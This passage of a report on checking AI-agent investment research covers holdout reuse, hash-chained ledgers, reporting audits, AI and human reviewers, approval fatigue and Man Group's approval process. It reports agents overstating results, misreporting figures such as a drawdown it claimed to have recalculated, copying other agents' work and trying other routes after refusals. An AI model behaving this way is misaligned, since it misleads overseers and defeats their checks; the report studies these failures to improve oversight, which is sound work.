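Researchers can depend less on a single period by repeating the whole search at several past dates, each time with only the data available then. Pan and colleagues propose this as a test of whether a system can keep finding useful signals or was lucky once. It takes much more computation, and a current model may have learned from its training data what happened after each date, although Pan and colleagues consider this risk limited for their task.

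A holdout also loses value each time someone learns from it. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* describes a song-recognition project in which Meiklejohn saw which songs a model confused, added a feature to separate them and ran the holdout again. The model never trained on the holdout, but the holdout result still shaped the next version. Likewise, anyone who has read about the QQQ rule now knows that it did poorly from February to August 2026. Zhang marks that period as used for this one candidate, but it would be safer to mark it as used for every similar idea.

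Repeated use may do less harm than this suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let agents improve models on eight ordinary machine-learning tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from the same validation data. Scores on that data stayed close to scores on unseen holdout data. Serious overfitting appeared when agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. Under those conditions, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score at 38 of the 102 points where the agent reached a new best score.

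This is only modest reassurance for finance. Those validation sets contained thousands of examples or more, while six months of trading gives about 125 daily returns, and patterns in returns are much weaker. In one experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the agents only whether a new model beat the previous best, instead of giving them its numerical score, and the agents did just as well. As a precaution, a trading system could likewise tell the agent only whether a candidate passed, without revealing its Sharpe ratio.

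*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm for checking many hypotheses on one holdout set, with a mathematical guarantee against overfitting. The guarantee assumes independent observations from an unchanging source, so it doesn't directly apply to market returns.

Finally, a holdout can become invalid even if nobody has looked at it, because a newly released model may have learned about the period in training. Xu and colleagues therefore call for a fresh memory check whenever a new model version is used with an old test window. Testing on data that doesn't exist yet avoids this problem. For one campaign, on whether rental prices for AI chips predict later forecast revisions, Zhang registered the test and the code that will evaluate it, and the program will not run until the required data is available. In November 2026, the data for the main test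 was not yet available.

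## Recording the work and writing it up

Freezing the rules in advance convinces other people only if they can confirm that the researcher followed them. They need a record detailed enough to reproduce the result and a report that matches that record. Agents make the record easier to keep because software can log every step as it happens, but they also make it easier to write a persuasive report about a weak result.

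### What a second person needs

This is a short specimen record of one small search. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Does 12-month momentum predict returns in large US stocks?" Test plan and pass mark fixed on 2 November 2026 |
| Data | Daily prices from the firm's supplier, point-in-time version 118, retrieved 1 November 2026; hash of the file |
| Stock list | The 200 most traded US companies on each date, including those that later left the market |
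| Code | Evaluator version 3.2, Python 3.13, random seed 11 |
| Model | GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning effort, 2–3 November 2026 |
| Prompts and tool calls | Full text of 6 prompts; 64 calls with inputs, outputs and times, including 3 errors |
| Trials | 20 of 20 allowed: 2 crashed, 17 failed a gate, 1 passed |
| Costs | 0.05% per trade; the profit disappears at 0.09% |
| Trade log | 14,212 simulated trades with dates, prices and sizes; hash of the file |
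| Result | Trial 12: Sharpe ratio 0.81 in the research period, 0.22 in the holdout; pass mark 0.50 |
| Human decisions | Ana Ruiz approved the plan (2 November) and opened the holdout (4 November); Ben Cole rejected the strategy (5 November) |

The retrieval date matters because suppliers correct old data, so the same query can return different numbers a month later. The trading cost at which the profit disappears lets a reader who expects higher costs judge the result without rerunning the backtest. Investment firms may also be legally required to keep some of these records.

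The record should contain what the agent produced, because rerunning the agent will probably produce something different, as it often did in Barton and colleagues' replay. Running the saved code on the saved data, however, should give the same backtest every time.

It is safer for the platform to write the log than for the agent's code to do it. *SysTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models turn written strategies into programs, lists missing audit logs among the shallow bugs that models fixed after one round of feedback. Another was code that gave different results from run to run.

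Mistakes and corrections belong in the record too. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, an audit of 91 trading papers, the first version of the analysis script selected papers in a way that forced one of the main results to be 100%. The author corrected the script to match the pre-registered plan, logged the change and kept the first output. The corrected result was 98%, so readers can see that the error made little difference.

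### What published studies leave out

Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, checked how much of this information published research provides. They rated 30 studies of trading with language models on whether a reader could rebuild each assumption from the public paper and its linked files. Adding up their ratings gives:

| Assumption | Enough to rebuild | Partly reported | Not found |
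|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the data and test periods | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Separate test on unseen data | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| When each trade takes place | 7 | 19 | 4 |
| Code, prompts, data and model versions | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Trading costs and turnover | 0 | 14 | 16 |

Trading costs are the worst gap, and a small example in the same review shows why they matter. A fixed rule that imitates a cautious trading agent traded ten large US stocks from January 2023 to June 2024. The rule returned 147% with no trading costs, 131% with costs of 0.10% of the amount traded, and 108% with costs of 0.25%. Holding the stocks returned 120%. A paper that reported only the 147% would not show whether the rule still beat holding the stocks after costs.

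These counts are provisional. They come from the June 2026 version of the review, which, according to *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, now withholds them until they have been validated. Other audits applied a less strict standard and found more studies that met it. *Short Windows* examined 75 papers with a trading test and found that 38 deducted no costs, 30 used a flat rate and 7 estimated costs from data. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, 1 of the 19 systems from the first search reported costs, compared with 46 of the 61 from a later search. The two searches used different sources and the researchers coded the results differently, so the increase may not mean that reporting improved.

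A reported number of trials can mislead if the paper doesn't explain what it counts. *Short Windows* found 23 papers that gave a number of trials without correcting their results for it. In 13 of them, the number was a count of repeated runs of one configuration with different random seeds. Those runs show how much the result varies, but not how many strategies the researchers tried before choosing that one.

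Both audits propose a reporting checklist. Yao and Zheng's nine items cover the stock list, data sources, dates, trade timing, costs, model versions, prompts, random seeds and released files, but not the number of strategies tried. The six-line checklist in *Short Windows* includes that number and the cost at which the result disappears. Neither checklist covers who approved what. A firm would have to add that, because it also needs to know who decided to rely on the result.

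### How a hash-chained ledger exposes edits

A log is weak evidence if its owner can quietly delete the failures. Zhang's program therefore keeps a *hash-chained* ledger. A hash, or digital fingerprint, changes completely if even one character of the text changes. Each entry in the ledger includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry = H(content of entry + hash of previous entry)

H is the hash function. This is a chain of three entries with made-up, shortened hashes:

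| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract fixed | – | a41 |
| 2 | Trial 1: Sharpe ratio −0.20, failed | a41 | 7c9 |
| 3 | Trial 2: Sharpe ratio 0.90, passed | 7c9 | e05 |

If someone later changes the −0.20 to 0.40, the hash of entry 2 will no longer match the 7c9 stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 then refers to an entry that doesn't exist. Zhang's program does not continue a campaign if the chain is broken. The ledger records proposals, rejections, trials, crashes, moves between stages and the opening of the holdout.

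The chain is weak if one person controls the whole file. That person can change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash in a fraction of a second. Removing the latest entries is even easier, because the shortened chain is still valid. The remedy is to regularly send the newest hash to someone who cannot edit the file, such as the compliance department. A rewritten ledger then won't match that hash.

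A hash chain can't reveal work that was never recorded in it, such as a search run in a private script. If the researcher then opens a new ledger and enters the winner as trial 1, every hash will be correct. The chain also preserves false entries just as it does true ones. To catch private searches, a firm has to control access to the data. If the data server keeps its own log of queries, an auditor can compare that log with the ledger and ask about any queries that don't match a recorded trial.

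### A lost specification

Part of the record was lost for the QQQ options rule that failed its holdout. Zhang's program had saved the campaign's frozen specification in a temporary folder, and the file was gone when it was time to open the holdout. A hash can't solve this problem, because it can only confirm that a document is the original, and nobody can recreate the document from it.

Zhang reconstructed the specification and checked it against the stages the campaign had already used. The reconstructed rule's discovery Sharpe ratio matched the recorded value to six decimal places, and the dataset's hash matched the one on file. Zhang opened the holdout only after these checks. The program now stores the contract with the ledger.

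Checking first was essential, because anyone who rebuilds a rule after seeing the holdout can choose the version that did best. The match is also strong evidence, because discovery had 221 trades and a rule with different trades or costs would almost certainly have given a different Sharpe ratio. But the match can't rule out a difference that had no effect in discovery, such as an exception for a kind of day that never occurred. It also can't confirm the pass conditions, which don't affect the ratio. That would be a serious objection if the rule had passed, but it was rejected, so there is little reason to suspect that Zhang relaxed a condition.

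### QRAFTI's audit trail

*QRAFTI* (Lim, Muthuraman and Sury, 2026) presents a research system that records how it calculates each number. It has three agents. The research agent interprets the request, plans the steps and chooses tools. The coding agent writes Python when no tool fits. The report agent runs a standard set of tests and writes the text.

The tools work on *panels*, tables with one value for each company and date. They do arithmetic, rank companies, calculate rolling averages, delay data and build portfolios. The system saves every result as a new numbered panel and logs the tool and input panels that produced it. It can draw these links as a graph from the raw accounting data to the final return, so a reviewer who sees a strange number can trace it back to the step where it first appeared. The log also keeps any code the agents wrote. Lim and colleagues suggest comparing the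 number of rows and months with data at each step against a reference, to quickly catch errors such as a step that drops half the companies.

When a conversation gets too long, a model condenses it into a summary of the panels and how they depend on each other. The summary helps the agent continue, but an auditor should rely on the original log because the model may have left something out.

To measure accuracy, Lim and colleagues had the system rebuild two published strategies, value and momentum, from descriptions in plain English. They compared each output with a reference version using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two series are exactly proportional and around 0 when they are unrelated. The system attempted each task five times:

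| Task | Setup | Average attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction only | All tools | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| First instruction only | Written code only | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| First two instructions | All tools | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First two instructions | Written code only | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Whole strategy | All tools | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Whole strategy | All tools, with a reviewed plan | 0.99 | 0.99 |

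In the last setup, the agent drafted a plan, criticised it and corrected it before running anything. This raised the average score for an attempt at a whole strategy from 0.74 to 0.99.

The best-of-five column is less useful than it looks, because picking the best attempt requires already knowing the right answer, which researchers never do in new research. The gap between the two columns also shows that the attempts differed, even though Lim and colleagues had set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

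The evidence is limited to two famous strategies, whose methods were probably in the model's training data. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so a return series double the correct one would still score 1.

A full record of the calculations can still leave out important details of the test. Yao and Zheng found nothing in the QRAFTI paper about test periods, unseen data, trading costs or the timing of trades. These details matter less when the aim is to reproduce a known strategy, but they would be essential for a new one.

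### Explanations and citations made to order

A report can mislead readers even when the record of the work is trustworthy. *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2025) is the clearest example. Novy-Marx and Velikov combined items from company accounts into 31,460 possible signals, of which 17,074 had enough data to test. After a series of tests, including adjustment for six known factors, 183 remained. Of these, 96 also held up against similar signals that other researchers had published.

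GPT-3.5-turbo then gave each signal an academic-sounding name, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three complete papers about each one, 288 in all. The three papers on each signal reported the same results but explained them with different economic theories. Each introduction had about 300 words of "hypothesis development", which the model wrote after the tests were finished. Some of the papers cited research that doesn't exist.

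The version published in 2026, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, covers 95 signals, and a summary on Velikov's website describes four papers for each. One paper explains the signal by the slow spread of information, one by companies' production and one by investors' consumption, while the fourth leaves the choice of theory open. If a model can supply any of these explanations for the same result, a sensible explanation in a report is almost no evidence that the signal is real.

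Novy-Marx and Velikov don't think explanations must always come first. They give the example of Newton, who is said to have thought of gravity after watching an apple fall. They also cite research by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, which found that signals from peer-reviewed papers and from plain data mining both kept only about half their predictive power on new data. So a published theory doesn't seem to have protected much against this loss, even when people wrote it.

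A ledger helps here because it shows whether the explanation was recorded before the result. If it came later, it should be labeled a hypothesis in the report, and someone should test a new prediction derived from it. For example, if a signal works because investors are slow to notice news, it should be stronger for companies that few analysts follow.

Agents also overstate what they have achieved, though the evidence for this comes from outside finance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test by the research group Epoch AI, which asked leading models to invent a way of training AI that matched a recent human method they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, but the agents' write-ups overstated their results. One test on one method can't show how often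 this happens in investment research, but the risk is similar because agents there also report on their own work and are expected to find something.

### Checking a report claim by claim

The remedy is to split the draft into separate claims and compare each one with the logged output. A sample report from QRAFTI, labeled preliminary and for illustration only, suits this check well. A user asked for a signal that reflects Warren Buffett's philosophy. The agent proposed combining quality with low price and waited for approval. The user replied "That sounds like a Plan!", and the system calculated the signal and wrote a report on its performance from 1994 to 2024.

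| Claim in the report, paraphrased | Evidence in its tables | What a checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Across all stocks, the strategy lost 1.15% a year | −1.15% a year | Accept |
| Among the largest companies, it earned a significant return beyond known factors | 0.64% a month, t-statistic 3.59 | Accept, but add that this was the best of five size groups |
| It is markedly effective for large companies | The same figure, with no trading costs and no separate test period | Weaken the wording |
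| Good companies at fair prices offer a margin of safety | No test | Label as a hypothesis |

The report discloses the loss but presents the result for large companies as the main finding. All the figures in the table are correct, so a program that checked only numbers would have approved the whole report. The t-statistic of 3.59 remains significant after a correction for five groups. The bigger problem is that nobody knows what would remain after costs, or whether the result would hold in a new period.

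A program can quickly check figures and quotations. In *Short Windows*, language models read the papers and had to support each rating with a quotation of 5 to 30 words. A script then confirmed that every quotation appeared in the paper. This rules out invented quotations, but a model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real one. When a second model rated 18 of the papers without seeing the first ratings, the two sets of ratings agreed on costs every time, but on leaks and trial counts only 89% of the time.

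The same method would work for a research report. Each figure would carry the number of the log entry it came from, and a script would confirm that the figure matches the logged value after rounding. Better still, the model could write a placeholder and let code insert the figure, so that the model never types a number. A script can also look up each citation to confirm that the work exists, but somebody still has to read the work to find out whether it supports the claim.

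Most of the checking time goes to claims made in words. Suppose a report has 80 figures and 30 such claims. The script checks the figures in seconds, and a person who spends four minutes on each claim needs two hours. That is little time to spend on a strategy about to receive real money. Checking all 139 candidates in an average Report2Alpha-Bench run would take 278 hours, so it makes sense to check only the few reports that reach a decision-maker.

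## Whether reviewers can detect a faulty result

A good record lets a reviewer check a result, but the reviewer may still miss the fault. Tests of a simulated client, AI auditors and human reviewers suggest that detection depends heavily on whether the reviewer examines the underlying files or only the finished report.

### A client who accepts the wrong result

Cao and colleagues built FINCosmos to measure how often agents deliver silent failures (wrong results in convincing reports). A language model plays an investor with a particular strategy in mind, including which stocks to buy, how to limit losses, and what trading costs to assume. The investor starts with one vague idea and reveals a detail only when the agent asks about it or proposes something. The agent receives no data and has to find prices itself, build a backtest that uses nothing from after a set date, and deliver the results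 with a report.

Four coding agents and Claude Opus 5.5 without any tools each attempted ten tasks three times, for a total of 150 sessions. A session passed only if the investor was satisfied and none of 15 veto checks failed. Programs decide five of the checks, a language model decides four, and the other six use both. For example, one program rebuilds the returns from the agent's list of trades and compares them with the report.

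| System (30 sessions each) | Investor satisfied | Also passed the four vetoes that a language model decides | Passed all 15 vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *All 150 sessions* | *35* | *17* | *0* |

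The investor approved 35 sessions, and all of them failed a program check. In 29, the agent left out the trade log or the prices, so nobody could rebuild the returns. In 15, it used data from after the cutoff or made trades before their signal. Fifteen sessions, some already counted above, contained a strategy other than the one the investor wanted. The investor's approval was still somewhat informative, because the approved sessions scored 50.8 out of 100 for quality, compared with 21.0 for the agents' other sessions.

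The next table follows the 120 sessions of the four agents through the workflow:

| Step | Passed this step | Passed this step and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy is the one the investor wanted | 25 | 25 |
| All data comes from before the cutoff | 55 | 15 |
| Each trade comes after its signal | 63 | 14 |
| The delivered trades reproduce the reported returns | 0 | 0 |

Most sessions failed at the first step because the agents asked too few questions. They asked about only 54–64% of the details they had not been told, and 66–83% of the details that remained unstated were wrong in their strategies. A researcher who writes out the full rule before the run should avoid many of these failures.

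In one session with Kimi Code, the investor was satisfied with a result that had silently failed. The investor wanted short-term reversal, which buys stocks that have recently fallen, but Kimi Code ranked stocks by 21-day momentum, which does the opposite. It also reported a maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) of 18.96% and wrote that it had recalculated its figures from the portfolio values it delivered. Those values give a drawdown of 21.91%, which exceeds the investor's 20% limit.

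The language-model judge agreed with financial experts on the four vetoes it decides almost as closely as the two experts agreed with each other (0.87 versus 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But in 10 of the 17 sessions the judge would have passed, the only checks that failed were ones that work from the delivered files. A human expert who read only the conversation and the report would probably have passed those sessions too.

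### How far to trust the FINCosmos result

The investor's approval shows what a hurried client might accept, but it is a poor stand-in for a professional reviewer's. The investor is Claude Opus 4.8 at low reasoning effort, and in each turn it sees at most 12,000 characters of the delivered files, too few to include a long trade log.

The agents also had little time. Each session allowed up to six turns of 300 seconds each, and 70% of turns hit the time limit. The research runs in Report2Alpha-Bench lasted hours, so agents with a normal amount of time might do considerably better.

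Of the 35 sessions the simulated investor approved, 33 had at least one of three serious faults: returns that nobody could rebuild, use of future information, or the wrong strategy. This is more informative than counting sessions that failed any check, because one completeness check failed in all 120 agent sessions and another in 119, so nearly any approved session would have failed something. Without those two checks, two sessions pass, both by Codex, although the returns that a program could partly rebuild did not match the reports. Experts examined a sample of 60 failed sessions and attributed 53 of the failures to the agent, 3 to the simulated investor and 4 to the grading.

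Agents can learn to pass these tasks over repeated attempts. Cao and colleagues gave Claude Code a memory that lasted between sessions and let it read its scores after each attempt, along with any explanations that would not reveal the investor's strategy. It failed every task at first but eventually passed all ten, taking 12 to 132 sessions per task (median 34.5). Among other things, it learned to deliver a trade log with prices and a table specifying each part of the strategy.

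Some of the original failures may therefore have happened because nobody had spelled out the requirements, and a firm can prevent those with a standard list of files to deliver. But the agent practised repeatedly on the same ten strategies, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that scores can leak information about a hidden strategy. The experiment doesn't show that the agent would pass a new task at the first attempt, as a firm would need it to.

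### AI auditors and false alarms

A reviewer that reads code can find errors that a report doesn't show, but it may also flag errors that aren't there. Ulesov and colleagues measured both with 48 pairs of short backtests. One version in each pair contained a planted error, and the other implemented the same strategy correctly, with the safeguards a careful researcher would add. Four models carried out 1,440 audits of these 96 backtests, under different prompts and sometimes from a written description instead of code.

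When given no list of possible errors, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 72.9% of the faulty programs and 93.8% of the correct ones. It often objected to the safeguards themselves. In one audit, it complained of unrealistic costs and cited a line that charged 0.10% per trade plus half the gap between buying and selling prices.

How much a flag means also depends on how common errors are:

share of flags that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

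Here p is the share of backtests that are faulty, d is the share of faulty ones that the auditor flags, and f is the share of correct ones that it flags. Suppose a firm audits 1,000 backtests and 100 of them are faulty. At the rates Ulesov and colleagues measured on code, this would happen:

| Auditor and prompt | Faulty backtests flagged (of 100) | Correct backtests flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are right |
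|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no list of errors | 73 | 844 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, list of errors | 100 | 188 | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, list and a warning that many programs are correct | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, list and warning | 88 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, list and warning | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini, list and warning | 100 | 713 | 12% |

In the first row, someone would have to investigate 917 programs to find 73 faulty ones. The 83 programs without a flag would include 27 faulty ones, about a third. The audit would be worse than useless, because the unflagged programs would need checking more urgently than the flagged ones. GPT-4o mini also finds every error, but seven out of eight of its flags would be false alarms. People who get that many tend to stop using the tool, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls disuse.

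Even the perfect scores are uncertain. DeepSeek raised no false alarms on 48 correct programs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7.4%. At that rate, if earlier gates had left only 10 faulty backtests in 1,000, an auditor that caught all 10 would also raise about 73 false alarms.

Asking for a tougher review didn't help. When the prompt called DeepSeek a risk manager instead of an auditor, its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 12.5%, and it missed two errors it had caught as an auditor. The models' confidence wasn't a useful guide to accuracy either. In their most confident audits, 35% of the verdicts on correct backtests were false alarms. Ulesov and colleagues have no human results to compare with these.

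AI review has also found real errors. When Gao and Xiao had agents re-analyse ten published studies, a separate agent reviewed the code and found five faults serious enough to make the results untrustworthy, and about 40 other major ones. One program labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. Another ran a placebo test, which should find no effect, on data that still included the real effect. Both would have given plausible numbers. The reviewing agent caught both before people examined the same work, but nobody knows how many errors it missed.

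### What the reviewer knows about the author

An AI auditor may check less carefully if the author seems reliable. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs with nine figures from company filings. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. The reviewer could look up the figures one at a time. According to its prompt, a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours.

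| What the reviewer was told about the drafts | Reviews with a wrong figure left in (of 40) |
|---|---|
| 30% contain an error (true) | 0 |
| 3% contain an error (false) | 9 |
| 3% contain an error, with an instruction to treat such claims as unverified | 7 |

Given the false figure of 3% and no further instruction, the reviewing model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. The instruction made little difference, as the model still checked nothing in 26 of 40 reviews after calling the figure unverified. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the brief.

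This was one model on one simple task, but the remedy is easy to apply. The auditor's prompt should leave out the agent's track record and stated confidence. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection but warning the reviewer about it did not.

### Automation bias

People make similar mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* divides the resulting errors into commission, where people follow wrong advice, and omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Silent failures can lead to both kinds of error. An investor may fund a strategy because the report recommends it, or fail to notice that the trade log is missing because the report doesn't flag it.

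The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* summarises another experiment, in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it.

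A study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose figures Lijo restates, measured the effect of AI on finished work. The researchers deliberately chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. Those who also received an overview of prompt writing were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes.

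Current models would probably avoid many of GPT-4's errors, but the ones that remain may be harder to see. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested agents on building financial spreadsheets and found that on harder tasks the workbooks still looked complete, but more of the financial models in them were wrong. For Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the wrong attempts came from misreading the task or from poor professional judgement, and 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. A program can easily detect a broken formula, but it can detect that a working formula calculates the wrong quantity only if somebody has specified the right one.

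### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve every step soon stop reading what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has traditionally asked for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that anyone was careless.

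An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. A research vendor had them do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and the announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this experiment. Still, the true rate would have to be far higher than 13.6% to provide a reliable safeguard.

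The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. People can probably also judge a plan more easily, since a command often reveals little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Similarly, a request to run `backtest.py` doesn't show whether the program will read the holdout.

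A long history of approvals is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep the work moving. Even after refusing several requests, one practitioner watched the agent try another route and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

The volume of code also makes careful review difficult. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents write, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

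Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, so the exact shares matter less than the pattern, which suggests that reminding reviewers of the risks is unlikely to be enough.

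### Whether a second model is independent

Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% of errors. But if 10% of errors are undetectable to both, and each independently misses about 11% of the rest, each still misses 20% on its own and together they miss about 11%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring this below 10%.

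Models from the same family share training data and methods, so they probably share blind spots. It seems natural to choose an auditor from another company. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested this with exam questions that included a misleading hint, such as a claim that most people chose a particular answer. Qwen2.5-72B answered first. A second model then saw the question, the reasoning and the answer, and gave the final verdict. Averaging the four types of hint gives:

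| Reviewer | Accuracy when answering alone | Accuracy after seeing Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *No reviewer (Qwen2.5-72B)* | *77.6%* | – |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |

Only GPT-4o was clearly better than no reviewer. Kimi-K2.5 was the best model on its own but the worst reviewer, apparently because Qwen's reasoning misled it. The evidence is mixed for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the reviewer should come from a different model family. When the large Qwen model reviewed a smaller Qwen model, accuracy was 80.7%, higher than with four of the five outside reviewers. The comparison isn't quite fair because the model being reviewed was different. All of these models are also well behind the current ones.

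A reviewer from a different model family is still a reasonable default, but a firm should test each pairing on errors it already knows about. Wang and colleagues similarly used half of their questions to choose the best reviewer for each type of hint. On the other half, accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o reviewed everything.

Reviewers also need separate workspaces. In trial runs without isolation, Gao and Xiao's agents found other agents' output and copied it, which would make any agreement between them meaningless.

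Kimi's result also suggests having the reviewer work out its own answer first. For a backtest, a second agent could receive only the written rule and the data, write its own program, and compare its trades with the original ones. Any difference would point to an error in one of the programs or an ambiguity in the rule. Matching trades would be stronger evidence of a correct backtest than an approval of the first agent's code. Both agents could still misread the rule in the same way, so a person should settle any ambiguous wording beforehand.

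### Which reviewer for which check

Fixed programs are best for checks with a definite answer in the files. AI auditors suit code that is too long for people to read, if the auditors are given specific errors to look for and someone has measured how often they raise false alarms. People should make the few decisions that depend on what the firm wants or believes.

| Check | Reviewer | Condition for it to work |
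|---|---|---|
| All required files are present | Program | The agent receives the list before it starts |
| The trades reproduce the reported returns | Program | The agent must deliver trades and prices |
| Data and trades have permissible dates | Program | The timestamps are correct |
| The code contains no known type of error | AI auditor | A list of errors, and a test on correct programs as well as faulty ones |
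| The code follows the written rule | AI auditor, or a second agent that writes its own version | The auditor doesn't see the agent's explanation or track record |
| An auditor's objection is justified | Person | Few enough flags to investigate each one |
| The written rule is the intended one | Person, before the run | A plan in plain language, without hundreds of smaller approvals |
| The result makes economic sense | Person | Time to read the evidence before the agent's recommendation |

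The last condition is based on research with people. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they over-rely on AI less when asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. A reviewer could look at the rule, the costs and the yearly returns, write down a verdict, and only then read the agent's argument.

Firms can measure their own reviewers the way Anthropic measured its testers. They could occasionally insert a report with a known fault, such as a missing trade log or a return that doesn't match the trades, and count how many reviewers notice. If few do, the firm would have reason to reduce the number of reports or have a program do that check. The firm has to withdraw the planted reports before anyone acts on them.

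A check is worth doing when the error rate multiplied by the loss from an error exceeds the time the check takes. If a check takes two hours and a faulty strategy does damage equivalent to 400 hours, the check is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.5%. Lijo notes that to be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given level, the number of consecutive clean audits needed is about three divided by that level. For 0.5%, that is 600 reports. If ten reports a year reach a decision-maker, the firm would need 60 years to justify dropping the check, and the count should restart whenever the firm changes the model.

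## How investment firms approve agent-produced research

Investment firms seldom publish tests of their own reviewers. Outsiders learn how these firms approve agents' work mostly from interviews and conference talks, and Man Group has given one of the fullest accounts.

### AlphaGPT at Man Group

Man Numeric, Man Group's quantitative equity unit, built AlphaGPT to mimic how its researchers develop signals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). According to Man's description, as summarised in the newsletter AI Street, one part of the system proposes hypotheses, another writes the Python code, and a third checks the results for statistical significance, risk and economic sense.

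Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager, explains the approval process in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*. It runs roughly like this:

1. The agent states a hypothesis and explains why it should hold.
2. The system writes the code and runs the backtest. No person has seen the output yet.
3. People review the work, and developers read the code line by line before they implement it.
4. The investment committee applies its thresholds.
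5. An approved signal starts trading, and monitoring tools compare its live results with the research and track how fast it weakens.

Fang also says people review every step, which seems to contradict the second item. Most likely they review each step afterwards, from the log, so they can still reject the work, but only after the agent has run its search.

Man doesn't let people or agents change a hypothesis after seeing results. If an agent predicts that retailers with rising card spending will beat other retailers, and the backtest shows the opposite, the agent can't reverse the signal and submit it. A later run could still propose the reversed signal as a new idea, so the rule works only if someone compares new proposals with old failures.

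Agent signals must pass the same thresholds as human research, according to Fang. If an agent tries far more ideas than a human researcher, more of them are likely to pass by luck, and Fang doesn't say whether the threshold rises with the number of trials. Man acknowledges that more testing produces more false signals and lists prompt controls, validation checks and human review as safeguards.

Fang says the agent's log of its reasons for each decision gives "full transparency". Such a log helps locate where a choice was made, but it is weak evidence that the choice was right. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own reasoning last among the kinds of evidence an auditor might use.

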